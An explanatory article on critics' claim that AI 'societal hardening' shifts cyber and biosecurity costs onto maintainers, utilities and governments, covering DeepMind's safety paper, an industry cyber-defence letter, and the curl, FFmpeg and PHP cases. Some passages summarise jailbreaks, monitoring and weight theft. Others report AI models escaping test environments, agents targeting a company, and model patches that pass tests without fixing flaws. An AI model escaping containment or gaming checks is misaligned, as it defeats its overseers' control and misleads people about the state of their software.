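# Criticism of societal hardening as shifting AI risk onto the public

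## What developers ask society to do, and what critics object to

Societal hardening means making society harder to harm with artificial intelligence, rather than restricting the AI itself. For example, a hospital can close the security holes in its computer network, and a city can test its sewage for new viruses. Developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, now recommend hardening as one answer to misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm. They recommend it alongside safeguards, which are measures a developer applies to its own model or to access to it, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring or vetting users, or delaying a release. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, call hardening "societal readiness", and others call it "adaptation" or "resilience".

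Developers apply safeguards to their own systems, largely at their own expense, whereas hardening takes place on other people's machines and in other people's institutions. Critics object that hardening therefore moves the cost of AI risk, and the responsibility for it, from developers to governments, volunteer software maintainers and the organisations that run essential services. They add that some of the companies proposing hardening sell the products it requires.

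Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, where a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for instance to read private files or take control of a machine. When a flaw is reported, someone has to check whether it is real and how serious it is, which is called triage. Someone then has to write and test a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. Every organisation that runs the software must then install the patch, and each one remains vulnerable until it does.

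Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, depends on maintainers, the people who look after a project, often without pay. They check reported flaws and write the patches, which users then have to install. Some of these users are infrastructure operators, such as hospitals, water utilities and power companies, which cannot always switch a system off to update it. An AI model that only finds flaws therefore adds to the work of both maintainers and users. Some models now also write patches, which saves maintainers part of that work, but users still have to install them.

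### Google DeepMind's proposal

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. They consider AI systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They divide the risks into four areas: misuse; misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions; mistakes; and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems with no single one at fault. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and discuss hardening under misuse.

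To prevent misuse, developers mainly try to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would do harm with them. The developer first tests whether a model has such a capability. If it does, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around this training. Deleting the capability altogether would be better, but Shah and colleagues describe this as technically elusive so far. The developer also monitors use, for example with software that scores exchanges for probable harm, and lets only vetted people use the riskiest functions. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could often remove the refusals with some further training.

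Each of these measures is meant to stop an attacker from misusing the model. Hardening, the subject of section 5.7, is for cases where an attacker gets past them. Shah and colleagues have reason to plan for such cases, since they concede that training may never make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. They point to image recognition, where a closely related problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work and more than 9,000 papers.

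Section 5.7 is about keeping severe harm difficult to carry out. AI reduces the resources and skill an attacker needs, and hardening should raise them again. Shah and colleagues want to use AI itself for this, so that the abilities that help an attacker find a way into a power company's network also help the company close it.

Their examples come from three fields. In biology, they suggest detecting pandemics early, from public data or by sequencing wastewater to find genetic fragments that multiply roughly exponentially. They also suggest a way for people to report infections in their community without giving up their privacy. In cybersecurity, they propose working with infrastructure companies such as power utilities to patch vulnerabilities, developing software that is harder to attack, and reducing false alarms from attack-detection systems. Against deception, they propose tools that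 expose scams, citing Google's SynthID, which watermarks AI-generated content. They also want something like Community Notes, which lets social network users attach corrections to posts, for the entire internet.

Section 5.7 lists these seven ideas after two short paragraphs, and they are hardly a worked-out programme. The larger chapter on misuse describes measures that an AI developer can adopt, and some of the seven fit that description, such as Google watermarking its own images. But Google cannot sequence a city's wastewater without the people who run the sewers and the laboratories, or patch a utility's computers without the utility. The only sign of this in the section is the verb "partner", and Shah and colleagues do not say there who pays.

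That omission is weak evidence that they wanted to make others pay. They were writing a technical paper, and they say near the start that technical solutions are only half of the picture and need governance too. They also say defence is especially difficult in biosecurity, so a conclusion about patching software may not apply to sewage tests and vaccines.

### What Google has said since about paying

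Google has since answered the question in part, though not as a matter of principle. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated to version 3.1 in April, sets out the laboratory's rules for its own models. It provides for two categories of mitigation: security for the weights, and deployment measures such as refusal training, monitoring and user checks. It includes hardening as a premise, not as a third category.

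For a model that could greatly help with high-impact cyber attacks, Google DeepMind recommends security slightly above the second level on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. It acknowledges that well-resourced state hackers might want to steal such a model, but thinks automated cyber-defence and "social adaptation" could be used to respond to a theft, so stricter protection is probably not worth the harm to innovation. The company therefore counts on society to adapt when it decides how tightly to secure its own model, and does not say there who would adapt or at whose expense.

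Other announcements do include funding. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from a group of large organisations. *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026) announced Google's part in the grants. Four Flynn, a Google vice-president who co-wrote the 2025 paper, tied them directly to hardening, saying that AI would help to "scale society's collective resistance to cyber attacks".

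In September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program, which gives selected Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security firms early use of an AI model and a tool that together find vulnerabilities and write patches. More than 650 organisations take part. Flynn calls the head start an "adaptation window" and mentions no price. He also puts the total cybersecurity funding of Google.org, the company's charitable arm, at more than $100 million worldwide, and reports $36 million for 35 clinics that give free hands-on help to over 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities. That is less than $29,000 for each institution, which would pay for advice more readily than for new equipment. Google chooses the amount and recipients of these gifts, and Flynn does not relate the sums to the risk that Google's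 own models add.

In July, Google DeepMind (2026) and its sister drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, published a general approach to using AI models to help prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a new non-profit laboratory that will work on detecting such threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The British government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, but OpenAI's half consists of computing and model credits plus access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic's consists of model credits, access and technical support. Credits cost a company less than their face value if the price of using its models includes a profit margin. Google DeepMind offers research collaboration and "will look to provide" access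 to its models, with no stated monetary value.

### Adaptation as a general idea

The problem of who pays extends beyond Google, and a framework published a year before the DeepMind paper helps explain it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as adjusting society to reduce the expected harm from AI, taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they spread. They compare it with climate policy, where mitigation means emitting less carbon and adaptation means coping with the warming that happens anyway. They cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27 per cent of climate finance, but give no comparable figure for AI. They present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on the models, partly because they expect capabilities to spread as training gets cheaper.

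Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of events in which a company develops a capability, the capability reaches users, someone uses it harmfully, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Safeguards act on the capability's development and spread. Adaptation, which they divide into avoidance, defence and remedy, acts on the later stages. They illustrate the division with a criminal who uses an AI model to write spear-phishing emails, which target particular people to trick them into giving access to a company's files.

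Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The target company can, for instance, make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find. Defence lowers the chance that the emails work if they arrive, for example by training staff to recognise them. Remedy limits the damage once the criminal gets in. For this, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the company keep some false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot trust them.

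At each of these points, the target does the work and the model's developer does none. In the example of terrorists attacking critical infrastructure, the work is shared more widely, among states that agree to prosecute attackers, defenders who use AI to find and patch vulnerabilities, and hospitals that install backup power. This nearly follows from the definition, since a measure that takes the model and its spread as given will usually fall to someone other than the developer, unless the developer chooses to help.

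Bernardi and colleagues discuss funding briefly. They want governments, philanthropists and private bodies to set aside enough money for adaptation, and governments to give AI companies incentives to build and share defensive AI, but they leave open how to divide the bill. They also ask AI companies to accept delays through staged release, which means making a system available gradually so that society has longer to adapt.

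### The open letter of August 2026

Hardening moved from research papers into a public appeal on 27 August 2026, when OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Nearly 130 organisations, including Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cisco and CrowdStrike, had signed it when SecurityWeek published *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*. The signatories expect AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, putting hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure at risk. They believe defenders have limited time to use the same AI advances to fix weaknesses that have built up over years.

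The letter came at an awkward time for some of its signatories. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, reported that AI models had escaped test environments and breached several organisations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had targeted the company Hugging Face. The signatories do not mention these incidents. They address their requests to four groups.

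| Group | What the signatories ask of it | What they say about money |
|---|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat cyber defence as an urgent matter for its leaders; fix the most dangerous weaknesses first and check the fixes; upgrade or replace old systems; demand better security in what it builds and buys | Use cheaper AI models for broad coverage and the most advanced ones for the hardest problems |
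| Cybersecurity companies and technology partners | Test defences continuously against advanced AI; help infrastructure operators to install AI tools and verify fixes; share intelligence about threats | Make AI defence "accessible", at no stated price |
| Governments | Coordinate defence and recovery; widen vetted access to defensive AI; impose costs on attackers | Fund cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or budget |
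| AI companies at the frontier | Provide responsible access to models, training and hands-on support; build monitoring tools; make AI agents traceable; share tools and threat assessments with governments and maintainers | Provide "significant funding", especially for infrastructure defenders short of resources |

The letter contains no sums, deadlines or targets. The signatories propose ways for security companies to measure progress, such as the number of organisations they protect and how quickly they contain attacks, but give no figures for these measures. They ask both governments and AI companies for money without suggesting what share each should pay. They do not ask any AI company to hold a model back, and the closest they come is the phrase "responsible model access".

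The finance director of a small hospital cannot plan around the word "significant", although nobody should expect a budget from a text that 130 organisations had to agree on. OpenAI went somewhat further on its own. SecurityWeek lists three commitments: subsidised access to its Daybreak Cyber models for public bodies, non-profits, maintainers and infrastructure operators; a programme in which companies test their defences with authorised partners and report weaknesses privately; and continued publication of security tools and findings.

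### What the critics claim

A critic can agree that hospitals should patch their computers and still object to how developers propose it. The objection is that the proposal shifts both costs and responsibility to others while the developers profit. Security practitioners raised parts of this objection in response to the August letter. The claims about cost, responsibility and profit each need their own evidence, because any of them could be true while the others are false.

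One of the critics' objections is that hardening leaves other people to pay for a risk that developers create. Economists call this an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that the actor does not pay. The usual example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. On the critics' account, a developer earns money from a model that can also find vulnerabilities for criminals, and a water utility that never bought the model has to spend more on security.

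To show that hardening shifts AI risk onto the public, a critic has to show that the extra spending comes from AI and that developers do not cover it. Some of the spending does not come from AI. The signatories of the August letter have a point when they blame old bugs, weak authentication and neglected systems, because a utility that fixes these also protects itself against ordinary criminals and should have done so anyway. The critic can count only the work that a utility could have put off or avoided if attackers had no AI models to help them. Developers can also reply that attackers would get the capability elsewhere even if one company withheld its model. If so, it is hard to calculate what any single company owes.

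Hardening could shift blame for attacks onto the defenders even if developers paid for it. If a developer paid for every patch that a hospital installed, people might still respond to a successful attack by asking why the hospital had missed one, and stop asking why the model had helped the attacker. Critics think hardening encourages this shift, and the August letter gives them some support. Its signatories connect the coming attacks with models "around the world" and with the defenders' own bugs, permissions and outdated systems, but they leave out the July case, in which the agents belonged to the company that led the letter.

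Critics also worry about moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the resulting harm. A developer that expects society to cope may spend less on safeguards. Google DeepMind's remark about "social adaptation" looks like a step in that reasoning, although one remark does not show that the laboratory took too little care. Relying on outside defences is reasonable only if those defences exist.

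As for profit, the signatories advise every organisation to use AI models for its defence, and several of them sell such models. Others sell security products, and Google Cloud customers are among the first to get Fairwind. But SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) also lists banks and insurers among the signatories. Banks buy a great deal of security, and insurers that cover cyber attacks pay out when it fails, so both have reason to want the advice to work, whether or not they sell anything. Because a seller's advice can still be sound, to make this objection critics need to show that commercial interest has skewed the advice towards AI tools where a cheaper fix would do, or away from limits on the models themselves.

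## The work that falls on open-source maintainers

The claim that societal hardening burdens the public is easiest to check in open-source software, because maintainers do much of their work openly and several have described how AI-found flaws add to their workload. The company whose model finds a flaw pays only some of the people who have to deal with it.

### From discovery to an installed patch

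A flaw in FFmpeg, a free program for playing and converting video and audio, shows how the work is divided. Volunteers write almost all of FFmpeg, and Google Chrome, Firefox and YouTube use it. *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, an entry in Anthropic's public record of flaws its models have found, describes a specially made 336-byte video file that causes FFmpeg to read memory it should not. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, found the flaw. The file crashed the program in all three test runs. Up to this point, Anthropic had supplied all the resources, mostly computing time.

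Claude had rated the flaw critical, the highest of four grades, but during triage an outside security firm rated it only medium. Anthropic has engaged six such firms, which reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. The firm Ada Logics sent the report on this flaw to FFmpeg. A maintainer who saw only Claude's rating might have dropped other work to fix a flaw that could wait.

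By convention, whoever reports a flaw publishes it 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the patch comes sooner. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software, says that the company follows this convention. The delay gives users time to update, but it also sets a deadline for maintainers, who did not ask for the report.

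Once someone reports a security flaw, the maintainers have to deal with it. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a tool and code library for moving data over the internet, and estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and other blog posts from around that time, he describes how he handles each report. He checks the claim, judges its importance, writes a patch, works out when the flaw entered the code and writes a public advisory, discussing all of this with the person who reported it and curl's security team. Customers with support contracts pay for him to do this full time, while FFmpeg's volunteers mostly do it in their own time.

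The maintainers then publish a new version, but many people never install FFmpeg or curl directly. They install an application that contains a copy, which its makers also have to update. Six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, warn that an application built from many open-source components needs a patch and a new release of each affected component, in sequence (reported in Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*).

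Users who want to install an update may be unable to. Stenberg (2026) describes a meeting with IT staff at a very large American power company, whose scanner had found an outdated copy of curl on a Windows machine. They asked him to update it, but he could not, because another application had installed the copy and only that application's developer could safely replace it. He advised them to find out which application it was.

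AI has reduced the work of finding flaws far more than the work of the later steps. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects in a few months. A model can search unfamiliar code without speaking to anyone who wrote it, and a crash is an immediate sign of success. Judging whether the crash matters is harder because it depends on how people use the software, and a patch that stops the crash may break something they rely on. Somebody in the project also has to accept the change and take responsibility for it. Anthropic says that finding flaws used to limit progress in software security, and that verifying, reporting and patching them limits it now. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, but that is elapsed time, and nobody has published the hours of work involved.

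Someone also has to check the patches that AI models write. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two advanced models of mid-2026, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, to fix six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They varied the instructions, and in some runs let the model revise its work after an automatic check. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had low success rates. The models often blocked some ways to exploit a flaw but not others, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause.

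The six test cases were all hard, and newer models have since replaced the two that were tested. But if a patch can pass its tests and still leave the flaw in place, the maintainer has to understand the flaw to judge the patch, and that understanding is a large part of the work of writing one.

### What Anthropic has counted

Anthropic publishes the fullest figures on how many AI-found flaws get through these steps, on a dashboard it launched in May and last updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). The company uses "disclosed" to mean that it has told the maintainers about a flaw privately. Coopersmith (2026) pointed this out to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, the day after the first figures appeared. The May figures below come from his message and from Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing.

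| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found ("candidates") | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched flaws as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and judged 6,009 (94 per cent) valid. Only 1,862 of the reports to maintainers had gone through this process. Some of the other valid findings were flaws that somebody had already reported, but Anthropic also says that it and its partners have confirmed many real flaws that they have not had the capacity to report. The backlog therefore starts at Anthropic, which has far more money than the maintainers, before they hear about the flaws.

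The 12 per cent is a poor measure of whether maintainers can keep up, though a critic might read it as proof that they cannot. Patches lag behind reports, and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic probably also misses some patches, because it has to find them itself when maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. The 3,225 reports sent without an outside check may include false alarms, which need no patch, although some of the maintainers who received them had asked for unchecked findings. Even the 94 per cent includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach.

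Comparing the May and November figures is also risky, because the November count of candidates includes findings from other Claude models, while the May count covers Mythos Preview alone. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals, including the number of reports, fell between the October and November updates because the company found that many reported flaws were duplicates and stopped counting them.

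Still, the lag cannot explain everything. By 2 November, all the reports counted in May were more than five months old, well past the 90 days. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, they would cover only 39 per cent of them. The true share could be higher if many of the May reports were duplicates or if Anthropic missed many patches, but some of the 629 patches must have gone to newer reports, which lowers it.

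Maintainers also appear to fix the worst flaws first. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical, about 14 per cent, and only 22 of the other 1,066, about 2 per cent. Much of the backlog may therefore be flaws that can wait.

The best evidence of strain comes from Anthropic, which had little reason to invent it. In May it reported that several maintainers were "severely capacity constrained" and that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. It admitted that Mythos Preview was adding to an already overloaded system. Since then it has more than tripled the number of reports, but it has spread them over more projects, so the average per project rose less, from under six to about seven and a half. Anthropic says it considers severity and the maintainers' existing load when it contacts them.

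Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security tool used an older model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks. It attributes the difference largely to customers fixing code they own, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. If so, the scarce resource is the time of people who know the code and have the authority to change it.

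### FFmpeg's volunteers and Google

Google had faced the same complaint a year earlier. In August 2025, Niedermayer (2025), in *fuzzer and security issues*, told FFmpeg's other developers that reports had surged and asked for help. He counted 57 open issues from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them malformed data. Of these, 17 were security vulnerabilities, several of which already had fixes. He added that fully AI-generated reports were now arriving from Big Sleep, Google's AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, and that the stream of security issues was one reason version 8.0 was late. OSS-Fuzz has run since 2016, so AI can explain only part of that delay.

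The dispute became public at the end of October. Rudra (2025), in *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, reproduces the project's posts. Big Sleep had found a flaw in the code that decodes an old video format, and FFmpeg's developers said it affected the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a game from 1995. They patched it but called the report "CVE slop", referring to CVE, the industry's catalogue of known vulnerabilities. They asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to use AI to "find security issues in people's hobby code" and then expect volunteers to fix them.

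They also objected to a new policy that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in other people's software, had begun trialing in July, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Within a week of reporting a flaw, Google would announce that it had found one, and the 90 days would run whether or not a patch existed. According to TechSpot, Google argued that this speeds up fixes and makes software makers more accountable. That makes sense for a large company that is sitting on a flaw, but a volunteer project has no idle security staff whom publicity could push to act.

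Google can also reply that it did not introduce the flaw. FFmpeg aims to play every video file ever made, so an attacker might send a malicious file in the old game's format to someone who has never heard of the game. A volunteer who would rather not know about such a flaw is asking users to take a risk they haven't been told about.

This is a good argument for reporting the flaw, but it doesn't settle who should fix it. Google uses FFmpeg in Chrome and YouTube, so it benefits from the repair and can afford to write it. If nobody had been able to search such code easily, the volunteers could also have left a flaw in a 1995 game format alone for years at little risk. The repair is therefore the kind of extra work the critics need to point to, although it is a small amount, since it was one flaw and the volunteers patched it quickly.

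### Patches from the companies

When the quarrel broke out, Google already had an AI tool that writes patches. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) had announced it on 6 October and reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes over the previous six months, including projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Popa and Flynn say that projects accepted "many" of the patches submitted to important code libraries, but they don't give the number submitted or rejected, so nobody outside Google can work out the acceptance rate.

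The work Zorz describes still cited the 72 in September 2026. By then Google was using CodeMender more widely. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced in July that OSS-Fuzz would attach CodeMender's patches to eligible reports on memory errors in C and C++ programs. Each patch has to compile, stop the crash and pass the project's existing tests, and for now Google engineers also review it. Google sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code. Kilian and Ingram give no new total, but they concede that many maintainers have received large volumes of AI-written patches that took more time to triage and review than they were worth.

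Figures for other AI tools give some idea of that burden. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) covers security changes that AI coding agents proposed to projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Projects accepted 42.2 per cent of closed proposals in the first quarter of 2025, when a single agent, Devin, made nearly all the proposals. They accepted 66.3 per cent in the second quarter and 60.8 per cent in the third. Over the whole period, OpenAI's Codex had the highest acceptance rate, at 86.6 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Code had a rate of 58.6 per cent. Projects accepted only about half of the proposals from GitHub's Copilot in the second and third quarters. The roughly four in ten proposals that projects did not accept in the third quarter changed nothing in their code, though people may still have spent time reading them. The agents have improved since.

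Companies can also do more of the checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects, so the maintainers didn't have to read the raw findings.

FFmpeg's view softened in April 2026, when Anthropic sent it finished patches for flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The project replied publicly that "there are real patches they sent". Asked why it was not angry about sloppy AI contributions, it answered that these patches appeared to be written by humans, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Anthropic also promised $100 million in model credits and donations.

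### The experience of curl

Stenberg's blog is the most detailed first-hand record of how the reports affect one project. He first complained about worthless AI-written reports. curl received so many of them during 2025 and early 2026 that on 1 February 2026 it ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the worthless reports had stopped, but that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Confirmed vulnerabilities made up 15 to 16 per cent of them, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many more reports described ordinary bugs. In what he called an unscientific poll, people from Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and more than twenty other projects told him they saw the same trend.

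Developers can fairly say that the reports have become much better, but this made Stenberg's work harder, since a detailed report of a real fault takes much longer to deal with than nonsense. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. He was already used to working 50 hours a week, but now he spent almost every day on security reports, and his wife voiced concern about his hours for the first time. He wrote that the team could ignore the reports, but felt responsible for software running on so many devices.

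The maintainers took all of July off from vulnerability reports. Stenberg had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, which might have prompted worried companies to sign up, but none did. He concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may instead expect the work to continue without their money, as it has before. Apple, for example, has shipped curl with its Mac operating system since 2001 and has never sponsored the project.

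In April, Stenberg guessed that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. He later reported that the team had confirmed 81 by November. On 5 November, Anthropic sent 45 more reports in one automated email, after a curl maintainer had signed the project up for the company's free scanning service. The team accepted 5 of the 45 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining report recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the flaw the report warned about.

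On a generous count, 41 of those 45 reports, or 91 per cent, described a real problem, close to the 94 per cent that Anthropic's outside firms found valid among the candidates they reviewed. But only 11 per cent described a security vulnerability. The two projects are not strictly comparable, because curl's code has been checked unusually thoroughly and its team had recently raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability. Still, the difference helps to explain how a company can report that its findings are overwhelmingly valid while maintainers feel that they are spending their time on trivia. Some reports came with patches that were almost exactly right, but Stenberg says people more often had to study an overlong report and write the fix themselves.

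AI has also made up for some of this work. Other AI tools led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and AI reviewers now catch mistakes before the team accepts new code. In September a report revealed curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, and the team moved its next release up to 14 October to fix it along with 21 less severe ones. Stenberg does not want the reports to stop. He wants more of the companies that depend on curl to pay for additional developers, though he doesn't expect them to.

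### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The flaws in curl were mostly minor. A week after that release, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind some 70 per cent of websites, had to repair two flaws that would let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. They published fixed versions on 21 October, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the mass patching that followed worldwide.

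The two flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Researchers found several bugs in 2024, but nobody could turn them into a working attack, so they stayed in the code. On the day of the release, the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language's development, acknowledged that it had found one of the two flaws in 2024 and then stalled for months because it could not agree on a fix. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation called this "a structural failure". Only a small team of maintainers knew about this flaw, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026).

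Earlier in 2026, researchers at Calif built working attacks with some help from AI and told the Foundation privately. Whittaker does not say how much the AI contributed. AI is not to blame for the flaws, and the maintainers had failed to agree before the attacks. But the attacks turned a postponed repair into an emergency. If AI made the attacks possible, this is a stronger example than the FFmpeg flaw of AI making work impossible to put off.

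The people who handled the emergency were already short of time. In May, The PHP Foundation (2026) had reported that large PHP projects were receiving credible findings from new AI tools, while many projects faced a drastic rise in reports, many apparently the product of lazy AI use. It announced a team to help maintainers with triage, but PHP itself had only one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. When identifiers for the flaws began to circulate online in October, the team moved the release forward and a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). The Foundation wants companies that run on PHP to pay for its security. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation,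 a digital-rights group, Quintin (2026) asks corporations for staff as well as money.

Keeping the flaws secret until the patches were ready was also difficult. Chainguard, a security company, shipped the fixes before the agreed date. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified this, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argued that the reports did not stand up to scrutiny. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) later reported that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the official patches, which gives Lorenc some support.

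Whittaker judges that a wave of mass website hacks was largely averted, so the emergency work was probably worth doing. InfoQ reports that the people running affected systems also spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell that it had installed. The PHP project had published fixes for four branches, 8.2 to 8.5, but many services were still running older versions that it no longer supported.

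## The costs for infrastructure operators and governments

Most of the people who patched PHP in October could do it from a keyboard within a day. A water utility often can't work that fast. Its pumps and valves run on operational technology, computers that control physical equipment. Someone may have to stop a pump to update the computer that runs it, so most of the work for an infrastructure operator like this starts after the patch comes out.

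In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, at a pumping station run by the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff had to run the station by hand. The authority had never had outside help with cybersecurity. Its treatment plant dated from the 1930s, and it was building a new one for $18.5 million. The authority supplies about 22,000 people, which makes it larger than most in the United States, where about nine in ten of the roughly 50,000 community water systems serve 10,000 people or fewer.

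### What it takes to patch a pump

When the maker of such a controller releases a patch, the utility has to find out whether it owns the affected model, how many it has and which software version each one runs. Contractors may have installed the controllers over several decades and kept poor records. Larger organisations struggle with this too, including the power company that asked Stenberg about an old copy of curl.

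An operator that patches a controller also has to check that it still works with the pumps, sensors and control-room software around it. A large company can try the patch on spare equipment, but a small utility may have none, so its first real test is on the working pump. The utility therefore has to choose a time when it can do without that pump, perhaps at night when the storage tanks are full. It also needs people on hand to work the valves manually, because the patch itself could interrupt service if the controller fails to restart.

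Hospitals also struggle to keep their systems patched. A ward cannot switch off its patient monitors whenever a patch appears, and the hospital usually has to wait for the manufacturer of a medical device to approve any change to its software. Some equipment never gets a patch because its maker has stopped supporting it or gone out of business. The operator can then replace it or cut it off from other networks, which may mean sending staff to read it in person. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems not designed for today's threats.

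A patch can itself help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Google reported in November that attackers were using AI models to do this, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Attackers also move quickly once someone publishes a working demonstration of how to use a flaw. The security company CrowdStrike found that they picked up 88 per cent of such demonstrations within 48 hours in the first half of 2026, SiliconANGLE reports. CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks, and its figure covers software of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of how often attackers broke into infrastructure equipment such as pumps.

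Much of this work costs about the same for a village as for a city. If a utility hires one security engineer at a total cost of $100,000 a year, that comes to ten cents a person in a city of a million, $10 in a town of 10,000 and $200 in a village of 500. Sharing an engineer with neighbouring utilities would lower the cost per person, but someone has to organise it.

### Whether defenders have time

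John Gallagher, a vice-president at the security company Viakoo, objected to the August letter because of this slowness. *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI's Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense* (Alger, 2026) published his comments the day after the letter appeared. Gallagher agreed that people can no longer fix flaws by hand fast enough to keep up with AI-driven attacks, but disagreed that being able to find and fix weaknesses built up over years gives defenders an advantage. He said repair is "glacial" in operational technology, because operators must plan maintenance carefully, coordinate devices with applications and consider the enormous cost of a device that doesn't come back online. He found it hard to imagine these teams catching up within a few months without more concrete plans and a budget.

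He identifies a gap in the idea of a defenders' head start, the period when defenders can use a capability before attackers have it. A head start lets the maker of a controller find a flaw and write the patch first, but it doesn't shorten the time a utility takes to install the patch after its release, when an attacker can study it. If installation takes three months, the utility is exposed for those three months whether the maker found the flaw early or late.

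Gallagher gives no figures for how long repairs take, except to say that a delay of "weeks or months" makes discovery useless. His company sells security for operational technology, and the remedy he recommends, automated repair of connected devices, is close to its business. Automation could speed up the inventory and the installation, but the utility would still have to stop the pump and deal with any failed restart. His objection is weaker for repairs that need no patch, such as changing a password or disconnecting a controller from the internet, which a utility can do in an afternoon. The signatories also asked organisations to start with their most dangerous weaknesses.

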